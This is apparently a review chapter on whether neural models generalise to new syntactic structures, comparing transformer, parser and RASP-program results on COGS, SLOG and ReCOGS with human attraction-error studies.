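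Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, describes a parser that leaves more of the work to fixed rules. Its tagger gives each content word one of 26 types, and some of these types specify the side on which a word needs a partner. The type S\NP describes a word that needs a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence, and a slash in the other direction means that the partner must be on the right. In standard notation for such types, "the cat on the mat froze" comes out as follows, without the articles:

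```
cat: NP    on: (NP\NP)/NP    mat: NP    froze: S\NP

on + mat                 →  NP\NP
cat + [on mat]           →  NP
[cat on mat] + froze     →  S
```

An attraction error would combine "mat" with "froze" first. That makes a sentence, but then "cat" and "on" have nothing to combine with, so the parser can't complete the analysis. The same steps work for a subject or an object, and at any depth, if the tagger assigns the right types.

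Wei tested the parser with three pretrained models that turn the words into vectors for the tagger: BERT, ModernBERT (which gave 79.9% on SLOG overall) and the larger DeBERTa. These are the SLOG scores with BERT and DeBERTa in per cent, next to those from Li and colleagues:

| System | PPs 5–12 deep | PP on a subject | Centre embedding, 5–12 deep | All 17 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
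| LLaMA | 20.6 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
| AM parser | 100.0 | 57.6 | 99.5 | 70.8 |
| Directed types, BERT | 94.3 | 92.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| Directed types, DeBERTa | 97.8 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 90.7 |

The AM parser is perfect on nested PPs but much weaker on PPs that modify subjects. According to Wei, Apply and Modify contain no information about word order, so the tagger has to use different labels for phrases before and after the verb, and in training it has seen only the labels for phrases after the verb. With directed types, a PP has the type NP\NP in both positions, and the fixed rules determine how it combines with the rest of the sentence.

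With BERT, Wei's parser beats the AM parser on all five types that move a phrase to a new position, by an average of 29.9 points, and loses on all six types that test depth, by an average of 31.9 points. Wei takes this pattern as evidence that direction is what matters. But most of the first gap comes from relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", on which the AM parser scores 0%. Without them, Wei's parser leads by about 13 points on average. Most of the second gap comes from nested "that" clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"). On nested prepositional phrases, the AM parser leads by only 3.2 points at depth 3 and 5.7 points at greater depths. Wei acknowledges that the two systems differ in other ways, such as how they were trained, and that other explanations remain possible.

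The weakness at new depths probably comes from the tagger. Given the correct types, Wei's fixed rules recover the right meaning for 99.92% of sentences, so nearly all errors must come from wrong types. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised the average on the depth tests by 22.5 points. But even with DeBERTa, the score on "that" clauses nested 5 to 12 levels deep averaged only 64.8% and varied widely between training runs.

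Fixed rules can also make some sentences impossible to analyse. The AM parser scored 0% on questions like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because "what" belongs with "saw" and the line connecting them in the tree has to cross another. The version that Li and colleagues used can't produce crossing lines. A version that can produce them scored 36% on these questions, but did worse on most other types.

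These results support the claim that a system with the right rules and enough knowledge of the words will handle prepositional phrases in new positions and at new depths. They also show that the training data contain enough information for a learner that starts with such rules. Wei's tagger has only 30,000 trainable parameters.

Transformers may still be able to learn the rules, since BERT and DeBERTa are transformers and the tagger relies on the information in their vectors. The parsers also have an easier task than T5 and LLaMA, which had to write every symbol of a long formula, because fixed code writes most of the formula for the parsers.

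### A system that learned to nest but not to transfer

An earlier paper, *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026), replaces the fixed rules with learned ones. A tagger again converts BERT's vector for each word into one of a small set of discrete codes. The system then updates every position up to 60 times, each time using only that position and its immediate neighbours. All positions share the same learned update rule, so what the network learns about combining two neighbours in one place can in principle apply anywhere in the sentence. The system still gets a lot of help from its training targets, which come from parses based on a hand-designed set of directed types.

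The system scored 67.3% on SLOG overall and 100% on all six depth tests, including those with prepositional phrases nested 5 to 12 levels deep. It scored 0% in all ten training runs on prepositional phrases that modify subjects.

Hierarchy and modularity come apart here. The system learned to nest PPs far more deeply than in its training data, but could not use them on the other side of the verb, even though every position shares the same parameters. Wei's explanation is that the training data never have a modifier to the left of a verb, so the system never learned that combination. With the fixed rules of Wei's later parser and very similar types, the score on the same test was over 90%. (Wei gives a similar explanation for the failures on questions, namely that the training set has none. This is a mistake, since Li and colleagues' training set does contain questions.)

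### Simpler answers and larger models

Li and colleagues also ran SLOG with a simpler kind of logical form that has no numbered variables. In this format, "The cat on the mat froze" becomes:

```
freeze(theme = *cat(nmod.on = *mat))
```

The change greatly improved the pretrained models' scores. On PPs that modify subjects, T5 rose from 0.8% to 73.2% and LLaMA from 28.9% to 93.4%. On PPs nested 5 to 12 levels deep, T5 reached 63.0% and LLaMA 90.9%. The transformer trained from scratch scored 0.2% and 7.8% on the same two tests.

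Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two formats directly, because the simpler one leaves some meanings unclear. For "A cat wanted to sleep", for example, it doesn't show whether the cat is also the one that would sleep. But sentences like "The cat on the mat froze" don't have this problem, so LLaMA's low score with numbered variables must be due in large part to the format.

Petty and colleagues' models failed the structural cases of COGS even with the simpler format, in which formulas have no variables. Their models differed from LLaMA in size and pretraining, and COGS lacks SLOG's stand-alone noun phrases, so it's unclear which of these differences explains the different results.

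LLaMA's success is also hard to interpret. Its pretraining text must have contained a huge number of sentences with PPs on subjects, so fine-tuning on SLOG withholds only their logical forms. A high score could mean that LLaMA has a general rule, or that it already had a good analysis of subjects with PPs and only had to learn a new notation for it.

The same problem applies to today's much larger models, which these experiments don't include. Wei's July 2026 comparison with the directed-type parser takes all its transformer scores from Li and colleagues' 2023 tests of T5 and LLaMA. Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments with GPT-4 in 2023 left open whether it could generalise systematically.

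Deep centre embedding may be a cleaner test for pretrained models, because ordinary text very rarely has more than three levels. On depths 5 to 12, LLaMA scored only 9.4% even with the simpler format. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) trained T5 to transform syntactic structure before fine-tuning it on SLOG in the same format. The two versions of this training raised T5's accuracy at these depths by 8 and 14 percentage points.

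## Does the failure lie in the architecture, the training data or the test?

Much of the failure on subjects with prepositional phrases (PPs) comes from the training data and the test. A small transformer's accuracy on the object-to-subject PP test rose from 1.7% to 92.4% when researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to its training data, which still contained no subjects with PPs. Another transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5% after changes to word order and numbering. Researchers had first tried changing the architecture, which mainly helped with new words.

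### Changing the architecture

In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to longer training and relative position encodings. An absolute encoding marks each word with its place in the sentence, such as fifth. A relative encoding instead gives the attention heads the distance between two words, so "on" is one place after "cat" wherever the two words appear together in a sentence. This should make it easier to reuse a rule in a new position. But all of the improvement was on the lexical types, where the model scored 95%. It scored 0% on all three structural types.

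*Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) tested several design choices on 12 tasks, using small transformers trained from scratch. One choice was weight sharing, in which all the encoder's layers use one set of weights and all the decoder's layers use another, instead of each layer having its own. The network can then repeat in one layer what it learned to do in the layer before. Weight sharing helped on a task that applies operations such as copying and swapping to strings of symbols, raising the largest model's score on new combinations of operations from 75.0% to 82.8%. On COGS, it lowered the scores of four of the six models and barely changed the other two.

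An architecture that allows rules to be reused doesn't guarantee that they will be. Wei's system shares its learned rules across all positions. In COGS it scored 100% on all 18 lexical types but 0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects. It also failed on these phrases in SLOG.

Ontañón and colleagues got their only large structural gains by changing what the model had to produce. The model gave each word five labels instead of writing a formula, and a fixed program then assembled the formula from the labels. One label names the word's "parent", the word it depends on. In "The cat on the mat froze", the parent of "cat" is "froze". The best version scored 29.9% on the object-to-subject PP test and 68.1% on deeper PPs, while the models that wrote out formulas scored about 0% on both. The architecture still mattered, because a labelling model with absolute positions scored only 0% and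 13.8%. Ontañón and colleagues suggest that the encoder can analyse the sentence but the decoder can't turn the analysis into the right output, which fits what Yao and Koller found in BART.

### Variable numbers and long answers

COGS numbers its variables by word position, so the formula for "Noah ate the cake on the plate" contains the term cake.nmod.on(x_3,x_6). Prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, so the first number in such a term is never as low as 1. "The cat on the mat froze" requires cat.nmod.on(x_1,x_4). A model has to put a 1 where it never occurred in training and begin the main part of the formula with the prepositional phrase, which no training example does.

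Wu and colleagues checked the errors of models trained on the original data. No answer began with the PP, and the first variable in the PP's part always referred to a position that the model had seen there in training. Like T5's wrong word-class labels, these errors could occur even in a model with the general rule.

Deeper nesting causes a different problem. Each extra PP adds three words, so in "Noah saw the ball in the bottle in the box ..." the last noun is number 9 at depth 2 and number 39 at depth 12. If a number never occurs in training, the vector that represents it keeps its random initial values, and the model cannot learn when to write it. Moisio and colleagues consider COGS's two depth tests practically impossible for this reason.

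To supply the missing numbers, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables. This made the examples longer without nesting any phrase more deeply. Accuracy on the depth tests then rose far above the best earlier results that Wu and colleagues list for models that write out the formula, which were 25% for nested clauses and 35% for nested PPs. Much of the apparent failure to nest therefore came from difficulty writing long answers. Length may not explain all of it, since the models that Li and colleagues tested on SLOG also struggled with deep PPs whose answers were no longer than those in training.

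For the object-to-subject PP test, Wu and colleagues tried three additions to the training data. In 5% of the examples with a PP, they moved the object to the front of the sentence. They also scattered the filler word "um" through some sentences, which shifts the numbers without changing the meaning. The third addition was participial phrases such as "painting the spaceship", on both subjects and objects. These were the accuracies on the test, in per cent:

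| Added to the training data | Example | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects at the front | The box in the tent Emma was lended | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| Objects at the front, and fillers | The box in the tent Emma was um um lended | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Participial phrases with their own label | A leaf painting the spaceship froze | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| Participial phrases with the label for PPs | A leaf painting the spaceship froze | 82.7 | 88.7 |

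Wu and colleagues conclude that the numbering caused most of the failure. The first two changes support a weaker conclusion, because about 80% of the transformer's answers were still wrong. Moving the object changes its number, but it also puts a noun phrase with a PP in front of the verb, which gives the model evidence about where such phrases can go. In the last row, "painting" works just like another preposition, so the model has in effect been trained on PPs on subjects.

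ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, includes the longer examples, the fronted objects and the fillers, but not the participial phrases. It also replaces word positions with random numbers. "The cat froze" might become:

```
*cat(19) ; freeze(10) AND theme(10,19)
```

Under semantic exact match, any other consistent numbering also counts as correct. On the object-to-subject PP test in this format, the transformer averaged 4.5% and the recurrent network 13.4%. Both models did better overall when Wu and colleagues restored the word positions. The original numbering made the task easier in one respect, because a model could use a word's position instead of keeping track of an arbitrary label.

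### Do the training data support the inference?

A learner that meets PPs only on objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there. In the speech to children that Kim and Linzen searched, roughly one PP in nine modified a subject. If that were the true rate, the probability that 100 PPs in a row would all modify objects is:

$$(8/9)^{100} \approx 0.000008$$

That is about 1 in 130,000, and COGS-style training sets contain many more than 100 PPs. Bruns found 328 in one version of ReCOGS in a single sentence pattern, as in "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container". An ideal statistical learner with no other information would treat the absence of PPs on subjects as strong evidence that PPs cannot modify subjects.

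In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) propose a formal criterion for a fair test. They imagine a simple learner that is told the structure of each training example and the correct result of every step. For each function, it records the output for each input in a lookup table. The training data are fair if these tables are enough to solve the whole task. Every function must therefore appear with every possible input, but it need not appear in every combination with other functions.

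Their example uses the logical operators "if ... then" and "not", plus an operator "same" that leaves a truth value unchanged. There are eight sentences of the form "if A then not B" or "if A then same B", where A and B are each true or false. Four of them are enough for training:

```
if true  then same false
if true  then not  false
if false then not  true
if false then same true
```

They show "not" and "same" with both truth values, and "if ... then" with all four pairs of truth values. To evaluate "if true then not true", the learner looks up "not true", gets "false", and then looks up "if true then false", which it knows from the first line. It doesn't matter that "false" came from "same" in one sentence and from "not" in the other.

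Whether COGS meets this criterion depends on what counts as the input to the rule that joins a subject to a verb. If the input is the animal the phrase refers to, "the cat on the mat" gives the rule the same kind of input as "the cat", and the test is as fair as the logic example. If the input is the phrase's logical form, the rule never received an input like it in training, and the test is unfair. Moisio and colleagues take the second reading, which makes all three structural tests in COGS unfair. They reject the criterion as too strict because it would rule out structural generalisation altogether. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues define a sufficient condition for fairness but call it a minimal requirement.

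Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that the object-to-subject PP test isn't well posed. They draw an analogy with adjectives. English speakers say both "The cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". They also say "The cat is asleep", but reject "the asleep cat". Someone who has heard a new adjective only after "is" can't know whether it can also come before a noun.

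Jabbar and colleagues support this with experiments on ReCOGS. In one of its lexical tests, the name "Paula" occurs in training only on its own, and a transformer has to interpret sentences that contain it. The transformer scored 92% when Paula was the subject. When Jabbar and colleagues removed every name from subject position in the training data, the score fell to 22%. So even a lexical test becomes difficult if the training data contain no names in the tested position.

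They also did the reverse, adding training sentences in which PPs with "beside" modified subjects, while "in" and "on" still occurred only with objects. Accuracy on the object-to-subject PP test rose from 4% to 87%. Moisio and colleagues reply that this turns a structural test into a lexical one, and that the experiments show only that the structural test is harder.

Pretraining also helped. In a comparison on the same ReCOGS test, T5-Base scored 76% and Wu and colleagues' transformer, trained from scratch, scored 0%. Jabbar and colleagues think pretraining fills the gap in the training data, since T5's pretraining text must have included many subjects with prepositional phrases. But T5 scored 0% in the original COGS format, so pretraining wasn't enough there.

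### What people do

People sometimes make the inference that the test requires. Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, taught English-speaking adults a tiny language with five nouns, two verbs and one adjective. The verb came first and the adjective followed its noun. During training, the adjective modified only objects. Participants then had to describe scenes in which the subject needed the adjective, and they put it after the subject significantly more often than chance.

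Participants might have been copying English, which lets adjectives describe subjects. A second experiment therefore used a pattern in which English lets the adjective describe only the object. In "Emma hammered the metal flat", the metal becomes flat, not Emma. Participants watched one shape crack from hitting another, and they still tended to put the adjective after the subject.

Jabbar and colleagues aren't convinced. The participants' sentence could have meant "The cracked circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. Adults also already have decades of experience with language, so they are more like a pretrained model than one trained from scratch.

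The second objection seems right about COGS's training data. The participants already knew a language in which subjects and objects take many of the same modifiers, so their success doesn't show that a learner could work this out from COGS alone. Their success does make the test reasonable for pretrained models, or for studying how closely a model's generalisation resembles that of people.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, worked out which assumptions a learner would need, without training a model. They counted a test sentence as supported if its structure and words matched the training data once certain distinctions were ignored. With every distinction in place, COGS's training data supported 2.5% of the object-to-subject PP sentences. Treating a PP as the same whatever it modifies raised this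 to 60.4%. Treating agents, themes and recipients as one kind of position raised it to 92.0%. (The same assumptions supported only 22% of the sentences with deeper PPs.)

COGS therefore contains nearly everything a learner needs if it already assumes that subjects and objects can be the same kind of phrase. Maeda and colleagues supplied that assumption by hand. The remaining question is whether a transformer can learn it from data in which prepositional phrases never modify subjects.

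### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues show that it can, at least in large part. They define the type diversity of a category as the number of constructors that build its phrases. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, which joins a determiner to a noun, and "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Adding relative clauses increases the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding more nouns or prepositions doesn't.

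COGS has between 20 and about 400 words in each category, but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name, a noun with a determiner, and a noun phrase with a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues propose that this difference explains why transformers do better on the lexical tests. An earlier result supports this explanation. When Patel and colleagues (2022) added more verbs to SCAN, transformers scored almost perfectly on the test with "jump".

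The first new evidence comes from a variation on Wu and colleagues' experiment with participial phrases. If those phrases had helped by putting low numbers and early positions into the training data, they should have helped just as much when they occurred only on subjects. Moisio and colleagues removed them from objects and got these accuracies on the object-to-subject PP test, in per cent:

| Participial phrases in training | With their own label | With the label for PPs |
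|---|---|---|
| On subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| On subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

When the phrases had their own label, they helped only if they occurred in both positions. This is hard to explain by numbering, but it makes sense if the model must be trained on one kind of complex noun phrase in both positions before it can generalise another kind from one position to the other.

The control isn't perfectly neutral, though, because seeing participial phrases only on subjects and PPs only on objects is evidence that each position has its own kind of modifier. The 0.2% may therefore partly reflect evidence against a shared category. The training runs behind the 32.0% average also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

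In the main experiment, Moisio and colleagues added one construction after another and trained 12 models on each version. They used their own format for the formulas and ignored the order of the facts when scoring. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it:

| Training data | Accuracy on PPs on subjects (%, ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, and PPs on objects | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
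| + participial phrases on subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| + participial phrases on objects | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| + adjectives ("a big dog") | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| + plurals ("big dogs") | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| + verb tenses ("will walk") | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
| + two artificial constructions ("dogs a1 a bone") | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

The additions made the training set about 60% larger. To check that size wasn't responsible, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original set by the same amount, using old sentence patterns with different words. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%. The first row shows the result for this enlarged set. The added tenses are another control, because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. They raised the average by only four points, less than half the standard deviation.

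Some of the last gain, from 73.3% to 92.4%, may come from the close resemblance between phrases like "a2 a deck" and PPs. In "the dog a2 a deck", the made-up word "a2" stands between two simple noun phrases, where a preposition would. The formula has a different label, so the model can't just treat "a2" as a fourth preposition, but the pattern of words is the same as in a PP. The gain from relative clauses is better evidence for a general category, since "that walked" looks much less like "on a mat".

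These results weaken the claim that models cannot pass the test without direct evidence. No version of the training data contains a subject modified by a prepositional phrase, so on Moisio and colleagues' reading of the fairness criterion, the last version is as unfair as the first. Yet the models trained on the last version got more than 90% of the test sentences right.

### Do words and structures behave alike?

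SCAN allowed a more controlled comparison of lexical and structural generalisation. Moisio and colleagues created 120 versions of its training set with different numbers of constructors at three levels: verbs, verb phrases and larger commands that reorder three verb phrases. At each level, one item, such as the verb "jump" or the construction "opposite", appeared in training only in a single simple example. The models then had to use it in longer commands.

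Accuracy rose from about 0–3% with few other constructors at the same level to 60–90% with many, and the rise was similar for the verb and the two structures. The training sets were about the same size, apart from one that the researchers disregarded when drawing conclusions.

More variety didn't always improve accuracy. In the version with the most added verbs and no extra commands, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues explain that in a training set of fixed size, more constructors leave fewer examples of each.

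SCAN makes structures easier to learn by giving each construction its own marker word, such as "opposite", so learning a new construction is a lot like learning a new word. A prepositional phrase has no single marker, and the model has to work out which words belong to it. The SCAN results show that structures aren't always harder to learn than words, but they don't show that the two are equally easy in English.

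On a version of SLOG, the gains were smaller. More varied training data and changes to the format together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7% on 13 of the 17 types. Accuracy on subjects modified by PPs rose from almost zero to about 35%, but accuracy on subjects modified by relative clauses reached only 1.8% after the noun phrases became more varied. Moisio and colleagues left out the three tests of deeper nesting because those tests require variable names that never occur in training. Their experiments therefore bear on modularity much more than on hierarchy.

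### A shared category or better pattern matching?

Type diversity matters for the reuse of rules because a learner can apply a rule to "any noun phrase" only if it has a category of noun phrases. In the original COGS data, a learner loses little by keeping separate lists of what can be a subject and what can be an object. Once participial phrases, adjectives and relative clauses all occur in both positions, a learner with separate lists has to store each construction twice. A single category covers them all, and it also implies that a prepositional phrase can occur wherever the other constructions do.

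The experiments establish that changing the data improves generalisation, but not that it does so by giving the model such a category. The large variation between runs shows that chance differences in training also affected how well a model generalised. After relative clauses were added, for instance, the scores of models trained on the same sentences had a standard deviation of 18.2 points.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025) note in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* that a model's inputs and outputs don't reveal its internal mechanism. Moisio and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a simpler explanation also fits their scores. Sentences like "A dog eating a bone saw a cat" can teach a model to connect the first noun with the main verb and ignore the nouns in between. This flat solution would interpret "The cat on the mat froze" correctly without a category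 of noun phrases.

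## Can a model pass these tests without nested rules?

A model can pass these tests without nested rules. Bruns wrote a flat program that correctly interprets every deeply nested prepositional phrase (PP) in ReCOGS and gets 92.2% on the object-to-subject PP test. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model builds nested phrases. Bruns also argues that small trained transformers use a flat solution, but his evidence is weaker.

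### A programming language for transformers

The program is written in RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced this language, which is designed so that its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences with one value for each word. Some operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward network does. Others move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, much as an attention head compares queries with keys. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions, as the head uses its attention weights to average values.

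For example, these two lines find every word that comes two places after a preposition:

```
two_back   = select(indices + 2, indices, ==)
after_prep = aggregate(two_back, is_prep)

word          the  cat  on  the  mat  froze
is_prep        0    0   1    0    0     0
after_prep     0    0   0    0    1     0
```

The first line pairs each word with the word two places before it, and the second copies that earlier word's value. Only "mat" gets a 1.

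RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A compiler calculates how many layers and heads a program needs. In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a counting task and also trained its attention heads to match the patterns of a RASP program. The transformer got 99.9% of the answers right, and its attention patterns looked like the program's.

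### A flat program for "the cat on the mat froze"

Bruns used the version of ReCOGS that numbers variables by word position. His program handles "the cat on the mat froze" in four steps:

1. It looks up each word's class in a dictionary, which gives Det N P Det N V. Verbs also have finer classes, and "froze" belongs to a class whose subject can be the theme.
2. It compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, each for one kind of simple sentence. The one that fits is a noun phrase followed by a verb like "froze". This pattern has one role to fill, the theme.
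3. It counts the nouns from the left to fill the role, but ignores any noun that belongs to a preposition. This rules out "mat", so the theme is "cat".
4. It writes the formula one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the whole program runs again on the sentence and the output so far, and counts what it has already written to find out what comes next.

The result is:

```
*cat(1) ; *mat(4) ; freeze(5) AND theme(5,1) AND nmod.on(1,4)
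```

A noun phrase in these patterns is only a name or a determiner plus a noun. The program never combines the words "the cat on the mat" into a larger unit.

Bruns added the "ignore" rule in the third step to fit the training data, which contain no subjects with prepositional phrases. In "A horse gave the cake beside a table to the mouse", the program has to skip "table" to find the recipient. The same rule applies on both sides of the verb, so it also works for subjects, which makes the program modular even though it has no hierarchy.

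These are its scores in per cent, next to the averages of 20 two-layer transformers that Bruns trained on the same format:

| Test | Flat program | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| PPs nested up to 12 deep | 100 | 40.2 |
| "That" clauses nested up to 12 deep | 100 | 52.4 |
| PP on a subject | 92.2 | 19.7 |

Bruns attributes the program's errors on subjects to a mistake he made while writing it in a hurry, not to a limit of the approach.

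The program shows that a transformer could do the task this way, but not that it would learn to do so in training. Short RASP programs describe functions that are easy for transformers to represent, according to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). But *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialised transformer probably mixes many computations together at first. Bruns's program is hundreds of lines long, and he hasn't worked out how many layers it needs, so it may not fit into two.

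Transformers compiled from RASP also differ from trained networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only hard attention, which either selects a position or ignores it, and often have more layers than they need.

### Why a loop is enough for prepositional phrases

The rule NP → Det N P NP is recursive, but the inner noun phrase always comes last. In "the cat on the mat in the hall", completing "the hall" also completes the two larger noun phrases that contain it. Computer scientists call this tail recursion. A loop can replace it because the program never has to return to an unfinished outer phrase.

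Bruns's program uses the loop that every transformer decoder already has, the one that produces the output token by token. It writes one relation for each preposition:

```
nmod.on(1,4)    the cat on the mat
nmod.in(4,7)    the mat in the hall
```

To write each relation, the model needs only the nouns just before and after the preposition. A twelfth PP therefore adds a relation to write without adding an unfinished phrase to track. The same is true of "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", where each new clause begins at the end of the last one.

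When the phrase is a subject, the verb still has to come after it, but the model only has to remember one noun, however many PPs follow that noun. In "the cat on the mat in the hall of the house froze", the noun is "cat", and the model can find it with the "ignore" rule.

### Do trained transformers use a flat solution?

Bruns reasoned that without the "ignore" rule, a flat program would take the noun nearest the verb as the verb's subject. He looked for this attraction error in ten trained transformers' answers to the object-to-subject PP test. He considered only sentences with one verb and a subject that is the agent (the one who acts), and only answers with exactly one wrong part. Of the 767 such answers, 765 had the wrong agent, and 740 of those (96.7%) gave the noun nearest the verb as the agent. For "The baby beside a valve painted the cake", for example, the model gave the valve as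 the agent instead of the baby.

With only one PP, there are few wrong nouns to choose from, and in this example the only other one is "cake". Subjects with two PPs are more informative. For "A girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", the model's formula listed the table as the one drawing, although the stool was also available. In all 22 errors of this type, the model chose the noun nearest the verb.

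The analysis covers only 767 wrong answers. If the ten models were about as accurate as the average, they gave roughly 8,000, so the analysis covers less than a tenth of them. Bruns says answers with several errors are common, but he doesn't try to explain them. He also leaves out sentences like "The cat on the mat froze", because the cat is a theme and not an agent.

Attraction errors are also compatible with some nesting. A model might build nested phrases after the verb but have no rule for a PP before it, and then fall back on the familiar pattern of a noun right before its verb. It would make the same mistakes as a flat solution without the "ignore" rule. So the errors are good evidence that the models lack a PP rule that works in every position, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the rule the models do have is flat or nested.

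Bruns's second experiment has the same limitation. A flat solution without the "ignore" rule should also do poorly on PPs on recipients, because they put an extra noun between the verb and the gift. He took the 328 training sentences like "Liam gave the monkey a chalk in the container" and moved the PP to the recipient, as in "Liam gave the monkey in the container a chalk". Transformers trained on the original data averaged 13% on the new sentences, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points. This agrees with the low scores on recipients in SLOG.

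He then added the 328 sentences to the training data of new models. Their accuracy on PPs on subjects was 22%, not significantly better than the 19.7% without the added sentences. The extra examples should have helped if the models had a single category for all noun phrases. But the sentences all follow one pattern, with the recipient after the verb, so they also fit a nested rule that applies only after the verb. Moisio and colleagues showed that small transformers can transfer more than this when trained on more varied noun phrases in both positions.

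Adding layers didn't help, as Petty and colleagues also found for structural generalisation. Bruns's models scored 16.2% with three layers and 19.3% with four on prepositional phrases on subjects. He acknowledges that much deeper networks may learn a nested grammar. All his models had fewer than eight million parameters and learned only one small artificial piece of English. His program also starts with the right word classes, which a transformer has to learn.

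### Attraction errors in people

People make attraction errors too, usually in the form of the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets are rusty". The obvious explanation is that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol (2002), in *Subject-verb agreement errors in French and English*, tested this with phrases that contain two PPs. They asked 40 English speakers to repeat and complete beginnings such as "The threat to the presidents of the company", and ran a parallel experiment with 56 French speakers. These are the percentages of responses with an agreement error when the first noun was singular:

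| Plural noun | English example | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The threat to the president of the company | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Last | The threat to the president of the companies | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Middle | The threat to the presidents of the company | 15.6 | 9.8 |
| Middle and last | The threat to the presidents of the companies | 13.1 | 4.5 |

A plural noun right before the verb made no significant difference on its own, but a plural noun in the middle did. Franck and colleagues explain this by distance in the syntactic tree. The phrase "of the company" is inside the phrase "to the presidents", so "company" is lower in the tree than "presidents", and its grammatical number has to move up through more of the tree before it can interfere with the verb.

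An earlier experiment also counts against nearness to the verb as the explanation for the errors. *Separating hierarchical relations and word order in language production* (Vigliocco and Nicol, 1998) compared statements beginning "The helicopter for the flights" with questions such as "Is the helicopter for the flights safe?" The pattern of errors was similar, even though "flights" is not next to the verb in the question.

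Researchers disagree about whether the tree is responsible. In Franck and colleagues' phrases, the middle noun is higher in the tree than the last one, but it is also closer to the first noun in the string. *Hierarchy and scope of planning in subject–verb agreement production* separates these distances by letting the second prepositional phrase modify either the first noun or the second. Errors depended on distance to the first noun in the string, not on distance in the tree. Gillespie (2013) likewise concludes that computing agreement during speech involves no hierarchical component. However, in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, Franck and Wagers (2020) report consistent evidence from studies of several languages that the tree matters.

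This dispute doesn't much affect the comparison with Bruns's transformers. Both explanations predict more interference from the middle noun, which would be "stool" in "A girl on the stool on the table", but the transformers chose "table". The kinds of error also differ, because the transformers got the meaning wrong, while someone who says "The key to the cabinets are rusty" doesn't necessarily think that the cabinets are rusty.

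*Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2024) makes a closer comparison by measuring which verb form language models predict after phrases like Franck and colleagues'. In recurrent networks, the noun nearest the verb interfered most. In GPT-2, a pretrained transformer, the middle noun's effect was about four times as strong as the last noun's, and error rates were similar to people's. Nearest-noun attraction is therefore not a general property of transformers. These results don't establish that GPT-2 uses a tree, though, because the two kinds of distance overlap in these phrases too.

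When neither noun has priority in the syntax tree, people are also influenced by which one is closer to the verb. Arehalli and Linzen cite an experiment with phrases such as "the boy or the girls", in which people chose a plural verb more often when the plural noun came last. GPT-2 showed the same preference, but less strongly.

Models that resemble people on one construction may not do so on others. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven pretrained transformers with up to four billion parameters. For sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed", the plural "posters" made the wrong verb about five times as probable, and the overall pattern was close to human reading times. But when the distracting noun was outside the verb's relative clause, as in "The cats that the dog were chasing", the models disagreed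 with one another and none reproduced the human pattern.

### Why centre embedding is harder

In centre embedding, several phrases are unfinished at once. A reader of "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased held escaped" has to keep track of three nouns that are waiting for their verbs:

```
word       waiting for a verb
mouse      mouse
cat        mouse, cat
dog        mouse, cat, dog
chased     mouse, cat
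held       mouse
escaped    (none)
```

Each verb goes with the most recent noun that still needs one. A memory that works this way is called a stack, and its size depends on how deep the nesting is. The PP loop doesn't need a stack, because at most one noun needs a verb at any time.

Theorists study this problem with brackets. The string "[()]" is balanced, but "([)]" is not, because its closing brackets are in the wrong order. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) explains that a machine can check such strings by adding each opening bracket to a stack and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open.

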